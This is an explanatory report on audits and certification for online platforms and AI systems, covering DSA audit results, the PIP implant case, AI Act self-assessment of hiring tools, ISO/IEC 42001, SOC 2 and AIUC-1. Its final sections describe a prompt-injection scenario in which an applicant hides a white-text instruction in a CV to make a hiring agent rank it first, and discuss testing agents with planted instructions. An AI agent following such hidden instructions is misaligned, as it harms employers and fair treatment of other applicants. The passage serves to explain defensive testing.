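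A better test would have kept a randomly chosen group of teenagers on the old recommender over the same months. If that group saw 31 such videos per 100,000, the change had almost no effect. An auditor who arrives afterwards can't run that experiment, and a platform might have good ethical reasons not to. Even a reliable fall in viewing would not establish that fewer teenagers hurt themselves. Somebody would also have to decide whether 30 was low enough, and the law gives no figure.

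More access to data would help with measurement but would not supply the missing standard. The difficulty also varies by risk, and a method that suits one risk may be useless for another. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025), who compare quantitative and qualitative methods for these audits, note that the risks range from illegal content to gender-based violence and the electoral process.

Auditors have mostly dealt with this by answering a narrower question. Albert found that they checked whether a platform had a documented risk process, whether it had linked risks to measures, and whether its paperwork broadly matched the law. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to carry out such an assessment, but did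 not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

### Results from three rounds

KPMG has counted the results of the first two rounds of audits. It audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in the results, but the reports are public, so others can check its figures.

| Reports published | Number | Negative overall | Positive with comments | Positive | No overall opinion |
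|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Late 2025 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Late 2026 | Incomplete on 1 December | No count yet | No count yet | No count yet | No count yet |

Wikipedia had the best overall result in 2024 and the highest share of negative conclusions in 2025. Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received the only fully positive result in 2025, while Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. The shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit report by December 2025.

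The overall opinions look worse than the conclusions on individual duties because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Negative conclusions fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. At a rate of 6%, a platform with 60 duties would still receive three or four negative conclusions. The percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so some of the improvement could come from auditors withholding conclusions they would previously have given.

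Platforms did worst on a duty that is fairly easy to check. Under Article 16(5), they must promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025 auditors gave negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of cases. On the duty to reduce systemic risks, KPMG's percentages correspond to seven positive conclusions, ten positive with comments, two negative and four withheld. Auditors can show that a notification was late from its date, but they have to argue that a safety measure is ineffective. These results therefore don't establish that platforms are better at protecting elections than at sending notifications.

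*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed the third round while reports were still arriving. It reports that FTI Consulting found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub had refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument and so judged the substance of a safety measure, which these audits seldom do.

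The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors may make such judgments more common, since they give auditors an outside standard. Most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines. Even so, Scott and Jahangir warn that the published documents do not address whether companies keep their users safe.

### Declining to conclude

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that nine of the 19 first-round reports contained several disclaimers of opinion. The most important reason was that the European Commission was already investigating the platform. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 duties, including the main ones on systemic risk. AliExpress, Instagram and TikTok also received no conclusion on systemic risk.

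The auditors were following a position paper from the European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte. The group argues that the Commission may hold significant evidence that the auditor has not seen, so the auditor can't be confident of any conclusion. Albert suspects another motive, fear of legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts the auditor.

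Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 expressly allows auditors to skip duties under investigation. EY itself stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. The accountants' argument has some force, because they would be embarrassed to miss evidence in the regulator's files, but someone outside an audit can always hold evidence that the auditor lacks. The rules also require auditors to test a duty when they have reasonable doubts about it. Holznagel argues that an official investigation should count as grounds for doubt, which would mean that it calls for more testing.

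Auditors also left some duties unassessed for simpler reasons. Zalando's first auditor could not test a duty on out-of-court disputes because the Commission had not yet published its list of dispute-settlement bodies. In X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), FTI left out duties for which it had too little evidence to give any level of assurance.

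FTI did, however, reach conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating at X. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from data but did not give it to FTI. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a safety measure, and FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up also created risks.

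X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and withheld conclusions on the matters under investigation. By KPMG's count, X then had no negative conclusions on individual duties. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, whereas EY had given Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason.

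The law allows a company to change auditors, and Albert accepts that regular rotation can protect independence. But the rules on fees and other services do little to protect an auditor from losing a client after a critical report, and other firms will have noticed that this happened to FTI.

### Who sets the benchmarks

EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, that it would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Meta was responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For its audit criteria, EY copied the Act's wording and added Meta's definition where one existed. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook report where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

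Some of these definitions matter a great deal to users. Meta interpreted "without undue delay", in the rules on users' complaints, as 72 hours. The Act also requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and Meta set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the person for 24 hours. An auditor can establish with high confidence that Facebook kept to these figures, but EY did not address whether a court would accept seven violations as the right threshold.

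A practical failing can also go unreported because of this caution. Large platforms must offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that this version was "non-sticky" on Facebook and Instagram, meaning that a user's choice of it did not last. EY did not mention this as a problem. Holznagel attributes the omission to EY never having worked out what a real choice between the two versions would require.

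This is partly because the delegated regulation requires auditors to define their criteria using information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel thinks this requirement can cover only the choice of measurements, since auditors are legally required to assess compliance with the Act, not with a company's interpretation of it. That reading seems better, and auditors can use the category "positive with comments" to criticise a weak benchmark. In the first round, KPMG found that many benchmarks were ambiguous or hard to audit.

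The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre, found that the first assessments and audits were vague about the data, metrics and methods they used to judge whether safety measures work. It also found that most paid too little attention to how a platform's design contributes to risk.

The auditors mainly answer that the law is too vague to support firmer judgments. KPMG attributes the many comments on Articles 34 and 35 to their "broad and subjective interpretation" and calls for further guidance. CCIA Europe (2023), a technology industry group, had foreseen the difficulty and suggested limiting the first years' audits to duties with a yes-or-no answer. This would have produced fewer and firmer opinions but removed the duties on systemic risk from outside scrutiny. Holznagel would accept some disagreement between auditors, much as lower courts disagree before a settled view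 emerges.

The European Commission's rules already require auditors to examine whether safety measures are effective, not just whether procedures were followed, but the Commission has done little to enforce this. According to Albert, by December 2025 it had not formally addressed the auditors' habit of withholding conclusions during investigations.

The European Commission has relied more on its own investigations. On 3 December 2026, its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram or taken effective measures against them. Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments, while the platforms displayed millions of scam advertisements billions of times. Meta can still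 contest the findings.

EY had reached no conclusion on these duties in its first audit of Facebook. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary view, which makes the auditors' caution somewhat more understandable. A yearly audit of 60 duties can't investigate each one as thoroughly. But it could include the number of scam advertisements that users saw each year, which would have warned readers early.

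### Chatbots and AI search

The Act already covered AI features inside very large platforms. X is under investigation over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using the Act's data-access rules to study the AI summaries in Google's search results. Companies have also begun to include AI features in their risk assessments. In 2026 Google added to its assessment the risks from people using AI when thinking about suicide and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

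ChatGPT is now subject to these audits. The European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026). It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The extra duties that come with designation apply by January 2027. Under the delegated regulation, the first audited period starts four months after a service is notified, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. OpenAI's first audit is therefore due around the end of 2027, and the public may not see it until early 2028.

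It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT the audit will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, will be subject to the Act's duties. Many conversations involve no web search. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could give a positive opinion on how ChatGPT finds and cites news articles without examining what it tells a distressed teenager when it does not search the web.

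## European product certification, from breast implants to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes its system of checks from the law on manufactured products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. A company assesses its product before selling it, signs a declaration that the product meets the law, and marks it "CE". An outside body must also assess some products, but the seller of an AI hiring tool will be able to complete the process without one.

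### How CE marking works

EU product laws set general "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. A law might require a lift to be safe for its passengers, and a standard might specify how to test the brakes. European standards organisations such as CEN and CENELEC write these standards, known as harmonised standards, at the European Commission's request.

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities and outside assessors must then assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. For AI, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only once that reference is published. Manufacturers may choose not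 to follow the standards, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the law.

The manufacturer also compiles technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that EU lawmakers choose from eight procedures, lettered A to H, for each kind of product. Under the lightest procedure, the manufacturer checks its own work. Others require a notified body, often a private company, which the manufacturer normally chooses and pays.

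AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, calls the CE mark a key indicator of conformity but not a test. A customer could easily mistake the mark for an authority's approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number normally follows the letters, so a mark without a number usually means that the manufacturer assessed its own product.

### What TÜV Rheinland certified

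The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. From 2003, EU law placed such implants in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices. Full quality assurance, one of the procedures open to PIP, required a notified body to audit the company's quality system, examine the product's design and carry out periodic inspections. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

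A quality system is the set of written procedures by which a company controls its work, and a design dossier describes the product it plans to make. A notified body can correctly approve both while the factory makes something else. PIP filled implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, which the French authorities discovered in 2010.

The Court of Justice's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong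 silicone.

A small surprise test might have exposed the fraud at PIP. Suppose half the implants in its warehouse contained industrial silicone, and a laboratory could tell it from medical silicone. An inspector who had five implants tested at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.5⁵). Large-scale fraud is easy to detect by testing the product, but a company that knows the date of the visit can prepare for it.

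### The Schmitt ruling and its consequences

The lower German courts rejected the claim. The appeal court held that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected wrongdoing. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required.

The EU court disagreed about the purpose of certification, ruling that notified bodies take part to protect the devices' end users. But it found that they had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. They still had to be alert and act with due diligence. If they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations.

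This duty is weaker than it sounds, because a certifier that examines only what the manufacturer shows it may never see such evidence. If Schmitt was right about the invoices, they contained that evidence, but TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to examine them.

The ruling also left compensation to national law. The device rules required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but the Court of Justice held that this requirement did not by itself give injured patients a right to claim compensation. In their note *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the barristers Palmer and Campbell (2017) wrote that the court "ultimately bats the question" of direct liability back to national judges.

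National courts reached different conclusions about the certifier's liability, so a patient's chance of compensation from it depended heavily on where she sued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, overturned an appeal ruling that had favoured TÜV Rheinland in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

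In the trade press, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the ruling raised more questions than it answered. The Medical Devices Regulation, which the EU adopted later in 2017 and applied from May 2021, largely settled whether unannounced inspections were required for devices like these. Notified bodies must now audit the manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples of what it makes. The closest equivalent for a hiring tool would be to test the version employers are using, on applications the seller has not seen.

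### The hiring tool under the AI Act

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and requires conformity assessments only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment. The list includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, a description that plainly fits the hiring tool.

An exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts CVs to a single layout might qualify. The exception does not cover systems that profile people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics, and a tool that scores every applicant from 0 to 100 almost certainly does that. A company that relies on the exception must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Union's *Regulation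 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed some of the information that such a company has to register, including its summary of why the system is not high-risk. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

The Act places most duties on the provider, which is the company that develops a system (or has one developed) and sells it under its own name. Four of the requirements are closely related to fairness.

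| Subject | What the provider must do | What the provider largely decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test against measures set beforehand | Which measures and thresholds to use, and how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination | Which groups to compare, and how representative is "sufficiently" |
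| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable a person to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it | How to present the scores, and what warnings to give |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | Which measure to use, and what level is appropriate |

These choices can decide the result. In the earlier example, where men and women had equal selection rates but the tool favoured capable men over capable women, a provider that measured only selection rates could record a perfect score. An authority might object that the provider should have looked for the other disparity, but the Act sets no pass mark and, unlike New York City's rules for bias audits, doesn't prescribe a calculation.

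Some kinds of bias are hard to measure without sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The European Union lets providers process such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. This removes one reason for not testing, but providers still have to obtain the data.

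### The provider's assessment of itself

Employment systems follow a procedure called internal control. AESIA reproduces the Act's instructions, which contain three tasks:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the design process and the plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

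Nobody outside the company has to run the tool or read the file before the product goes on sale. The risk management and accuracy requirements call for outcome tests, but the provider designs and conducts those tests and judges the results. In conformity assessment, this whole process is called first-party assessment.

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance. It keeps the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It also adds the CE mark, which can be digital for software, and registers the tool in an EU database.

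The public will be able to read part of the database. The entry for a hiring tool must include its intended purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, a copy of the declaration, and the instructions for use. The instructions may be the most valuable part for a rejected applicant, because they must state the tool's accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A provider with poor results for some groups could argue that "where appropriate" lets it leave them out. The test reports behind the published figures stay with the provider.

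A public body that uses the tool must separately assess its effects on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

### Systems that need a notified body

Biometric systems are the main exception to self-assessment in Annex III. A company that sells software that identifies people at a distance by their faces may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. If the police or an immigration or asylum authority will use the system, a public supervisory authority does this instead of a notified body.

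Oddly, the rule requires an outside assessor for face recognition when there are no agreed standards, but the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own system whether or not standards exist.

The outside procedure is much more demanding. The notified body audits the quality system, examines the technical documentation, and can obtain the provider's training and testing data. It can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If other means of checking fail, it can get access to the trained model. Its certificates for systems in Annex III last at most four years, and it conducts periodic audits in the meantime. TÜV Rheinland had comparable powers over PIP and didn't use the ones that mattered, so the quality of this work will depend partly on how willing notified bodies are to upset a client.

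AI inside regulated products is assessed under a different procedure. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, the manufacturer follows the procedure in medical device law, with the AI Act's requirements as part of the assessment. The European Union clarified in 2026 that this assessment also covers the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards. Manufacturers of products that contain high-risk AI can still do this, but only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

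Jacobs and colleagues criticise this borrowing. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the older product law already requires a third-party assessment, and lawmakers wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. AI that deserves close inspection could therefore escape it if the product has few mechanical hazards. This point about classification holds even though the four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which oversees third-party assessors. They write in their own names.

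Some products are almost entirely outside this scheme. Vehicles have their own rules, and the 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must write AI requirements for machinery into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

The amendment also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for any compulsory third-party assessment of some systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models, and of AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly but, unlike PIP, no longer chooses it.

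### When a changed system needs a new assessment

The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. An unplanned update to the hiring tool that changed how it weighs gaps in employment would probably qualify, as would selling the tool for promotion decisions if the provider had assessed it only for recruitment.

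Changes to a system that continues to learn from new data after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool documents that the tool will retrain every month on recent hiring decisions, and that its ratio of women's to men's selection rates will stay between 0.90 and 1.10. A ratio of 0.93 would fall within the plan, but 0.70 would be hard to describe as a planned change. A vaguer plan, such as "the tool will adapt to each employer's preferences", could cover almost anything. This part of the Act would be much easier to enforce if authorities insisted on numerical limits.

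Retraining can also introduce bias. If managers at one company tend to reject older applicants, a tool that learns from their decisions can gradually come to do the same. The provider's original test figures would then no longer describe the system that company uses, though the provider's declaration might remain valid.

An employer also becomes responsible if it substantially modifies a high-risk tool, for instance by retraining it in a way the seller never planned. It then takes over the provider's duties and must assess the modified tool. The seller must cooperate, which since the 2026 amendment expressly includes sharing known limitations and giving access for testing.

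The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design later changes significantly. According to the European Union, selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A seller could therefore put version 3.2 on the market in November 2027 and keep selling it to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it left the design unchanged. Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of whether the design changes.

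This gives sellers a reason not to improve a tool. A seller that found a bias in its tool might have to redesign the model to remove it, and would then take on all the duties that don't apply to an unaltered tool. The incentive may be weaker in practice, because discrimination law would still apply to the biased version and few sellers can leave software unchanged for long.

### Deadlines, standards and notified bodies in December 2026

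The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union postponed them.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard takes legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses in Annex III, including hiring |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
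| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

Sellers of hiring tools do not yet have to make the declaration. A brochure that calls such a tool "certified under the AI Act" would be misleading in 2026 and still misleading after December 2027, because internal control produces a declaration by the provider, not a certificate.

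Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, EN 18286 on quality management systems, is finished. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month, reports that the other standards were still in development. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline of April 2025 and a later one.

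EN 18286 sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system, including its governance, documentation and control of the system's life cycle. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the separate international standard for AI management systems, it concerns how a company works. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the new standard with the words "This standard changes everything". That is optimistic, because a provider could follow it faithfully and still have no agreed method for deciding whether its system's data are representative or its accuracy is adequate.

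To finish the remaining standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on a standard if the earlier consultation on the draft has a positive result, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. If an equality group objected to a weakness in a draft on bias, the draft could therefore become the official standard before anyone dealt with the objection. The organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary.

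The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho has asked the Commission to address how open the development of these standards is. Her office had already questioned the Commission about how it reviews the standards and who can take part in writing them. These questions matter more for AI than for most products, because a committee that decides what counts as sufficiently representative data also partly decides how much unequal treatment the law allows.

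The arrangements for notified bodies are also incomplete. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025, but the European Union did not add the codes that define each body's field until July 2026. The codes separate biometric systems from AI in products such as medical devices. They also distinguish between technologies, with one code for generative AI and another that includes AI agents. A body competent to assess software that reads X-rays may therefore not be competent to assess a chatbot. The Commission lists designated bodies and their fields in its NANDO database, where a buyer can check that the body that issued a certificate has the right code.

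Notified bodies that already assess products under older laws, such as those for medical devices, may temporarily assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked the bodies' independence and competence against parts of the AI Act. The amendment's preamble describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the duties on those products begin. The binding text requires the bodies to apply for designation by 28 January 2028 but does not clearly state what happens to a body still waiting for an answer. Manufacturers of AI medical devices would be wise to ask their notified body about this well before that date.

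### How much a self-declaration is worth

Critics of the Act's approach can argue that a provider's declaration certifies very little about fundamental rights. The provider chooses the measures of fairness, runs the tests, interprets words such as "appropriate" and declares that it complies. Technical standards may narrow these choices, but they work best for properties that people can agree how to measure, such as the strength of a cable. Whether an employer treated a woman unfairly because of a gap in her work record depends on the job, the reason for the gap and the law of the country concerned.

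Third-party assessment would not necessarily solve this. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess. The PIP case gives that criticism some weight. A notified body would also have no better definition of "appropriate" than the provider has.

Defenders can reply that the declaration is only the first step. It ties a named company to a specific claim, and the company must keep the supporting file for ten years. Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products after sale, can demand the documentation and data sets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can also order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for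 smaller firms.

Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that enforce equality law can also request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or the employer if necessary. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the authority to have the system tested. Under EU discrimination law, the burden of proof shifts to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, and a provider's own test figures might supply those facts.

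The PIP case partly supports this reply, since a public authority uncovered the fraud after the certifier had missed it for years. But such remedies can be slow. Elisabeth Schmitt received her implants in 2008, and the Paris appeal court did not rule on the certifier's negligence until 2021. Liability may also be a weaker threat for hiring software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a rejected applicant would generally have to rely on discrimination law.

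Harm from a hiring tool is also much harder to notice than harm from an implant. A patient whose implant ruptures goes to a doctor, and several ruptures may alert an authority. A rejected applicant cannot tell from the rejection whether it was fair, and only a comparison across many applicants will reveal a pattern. Authorities that wait for complaints will probably miss most of the harm, so they would do better to request the files of widely used tools and test a sample of those tools themselves.

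The defenders seem right that the declaration has legal value, but how much depends on how precise the documentation is. If the file states that version 3.2 shortlisted 75% of capable men and 74% of capable women in a test on 50,000 applications, an authority can repeat the test and catch a false statement. The authority could disprove almost nothing in a file that states only that the provider found the level of bias acceptable.

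The Act lets the Commission extend the notified-body route to employment and the other uses in Annex III without new legislation, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission will have little evidence about internal control until some time after December 2027. The exemption for older systems will delay that evidence further, because many of the tools in use will never have gone through internal control.

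## Certificates for AI management systems and AI agents

The seller of the hiring tool can advertise an outside certification without waiting for the AI Act. It can already pay a certifier to audit how it manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. If it sells an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks such as answering customers or editing files with little supervision, it can also pay an auditor to test the agent under a newer private standard called AIUC-1. The ISO certificate covers an organisation and the AIUC-1 certificate covers an agent, but a buyer could easily take either as proof that the product is safe.

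### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation decides which of its activities the system covers. It then writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities to named people, assesses the risks and decides what to do about them. It must consider how its AI could affect individuals and society, audit itself, report the results to senior managers and correct what goes wrong.

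An annex lists 38 controls, specific measures such as recording where training data came from or giving people a way to report harm. The organisation compares this list with its own plans and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including or excluding each control. A company that only buys AI could reasonably exclude controls on development, but the seller of a hiring tool would struggle to justify excluding those on data quality. An employer could learn a good deal from the seller's statement, but the seller has no duty to publish it.

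The standard sets no limit on error rates or unequal treatment. Suppose the seller identifies a risk that its tool will shortlist women less often than men, decides that a ratio of 0.70 is acceptable, and tests every quarter. The results are 0.72 and 0.74, and managers review and sign them. An auditor might object if the threshold conflicted with a law that the seller had to follow. Otherwise the management system has worked as designed, even though the tool would fail the 0.80 test that the seller and the accountants agreed on earlier.

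### The audit and the three-year cycle

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents, check that the organisation is ready and plan the rest of the work. In stage 2 they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe. At the hiring-tool company, they might pick three of last year's releases and ask for the bias tests and the name of the person who approved them.

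If the tests for one release are missing, the auditors record a nonconformity. Before granting the certificate, the certifier must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the management system, and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. It normally agrees the dates with the client beforehand, so these visits have the same weakness as TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP.

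ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. They cover what auditors must know about AI and how certifiers calculate the length of an audit. The rules on length matter because certifiers compete for clients and can lower their prices most easily by sending fewer people for fewer days.

### Reading the scope line

Every certificate has a scope line, which lists the activities it covers. Suppose the seller's scope line is "The AI management system for the development and support of the document-conversion service at the Leeds office." The seller advertises itself on its website as "ISO 42001 certified", which is also true. But the conversion service only puts CVs into a single layout. Another team, in another city, builds the model that scores applicants, and no auditor has looked at that team's work.

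An employer should therefore check that the certificate names the company that will sign the contract, the product it wants to buy and the place where the seller develops it. The employer should also check which role the certificate covers, because a company certified for using other people's AI may not be certified for building its own. A wide scope is better than a narrow one, but even a certificate covering "all AI products" would certify only the seller's management system.

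In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads the American certifier Schellman, warns that customers may mistake a favourable report on a limited scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state what the assessor left out. Schellman sells these assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but buyers can follow the advice at no cost.

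### SOC 2 and the controls around an agent

Software companies in the United States often offer customers a SOC 2 report. Licensed accountants examine the company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the others to include.

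According to the accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, a Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they operated over a period. If the seller's rule is that only five employees may open applicants' files, a Type 1 report can establish that the rule and the software settings exist. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would also sample several months of access records.

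SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification, as the AICPA stresses in a Journal of Accountancy podcast. The customer gets a report with an opinion, a description of the system and, in a Type 2 report, the tests and their results. The report is far more informative than a one-page certificate, but companies usually share it only with customers who promise to keep it confidential.

The report contains little about how an AI agent behaves. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to accounting firms, notes in *What AIUC-1 certification means for AI in audit* that SOC 2 reports cover the vendor as a company, not what an agent does when it receives a malicious prompt, a malformed document or a request outside its remit. Suppose the hiring tool becomes an agent that reads applications and books interviews, and an applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV to rank that CV first. The seller's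 controls on staff access could work perfectly while the agent follows the hidden instruction.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported the start of the consultation in October. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

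### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a young firm that sells certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents, created the AIUC-1 standard to try to fill this gap. Schellman, the first firm to audit against it, argues that agents need their own standard because their mistakes spread. Developers can correct a model's faulty predictions by retraining it, but by then an agent may have accessed the wrong data or triggered a chain of actions in other systems.

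The standard has more than 50 safeguards in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. A certificate lasts a year, and an outside tester examines the agent every quarter, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose writer belongs to the consortium that advises on the standard. AIUC updates the requirements each quarter to reflect new research and real incidents.

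Testing an agent's behaviour improves on inspecting documents. For the hiring agent, a tester could plant hidden instructions in 300 CVs and count how often the agent follows them. If it never does, the employer has evidence that the agent resists such instructions, which neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report would have provided.

An agent that gives way to 1% of attacks still has about a 5% chance of resisting 300 in a row. At that rate, 10,000 hostile CVs a year would produce about 100 failures. Real attackers also do more damage than a random sample of attacks suggests, because they repeat whatever works. An agent that resists every attack could still mark down women for gaps in their work record.

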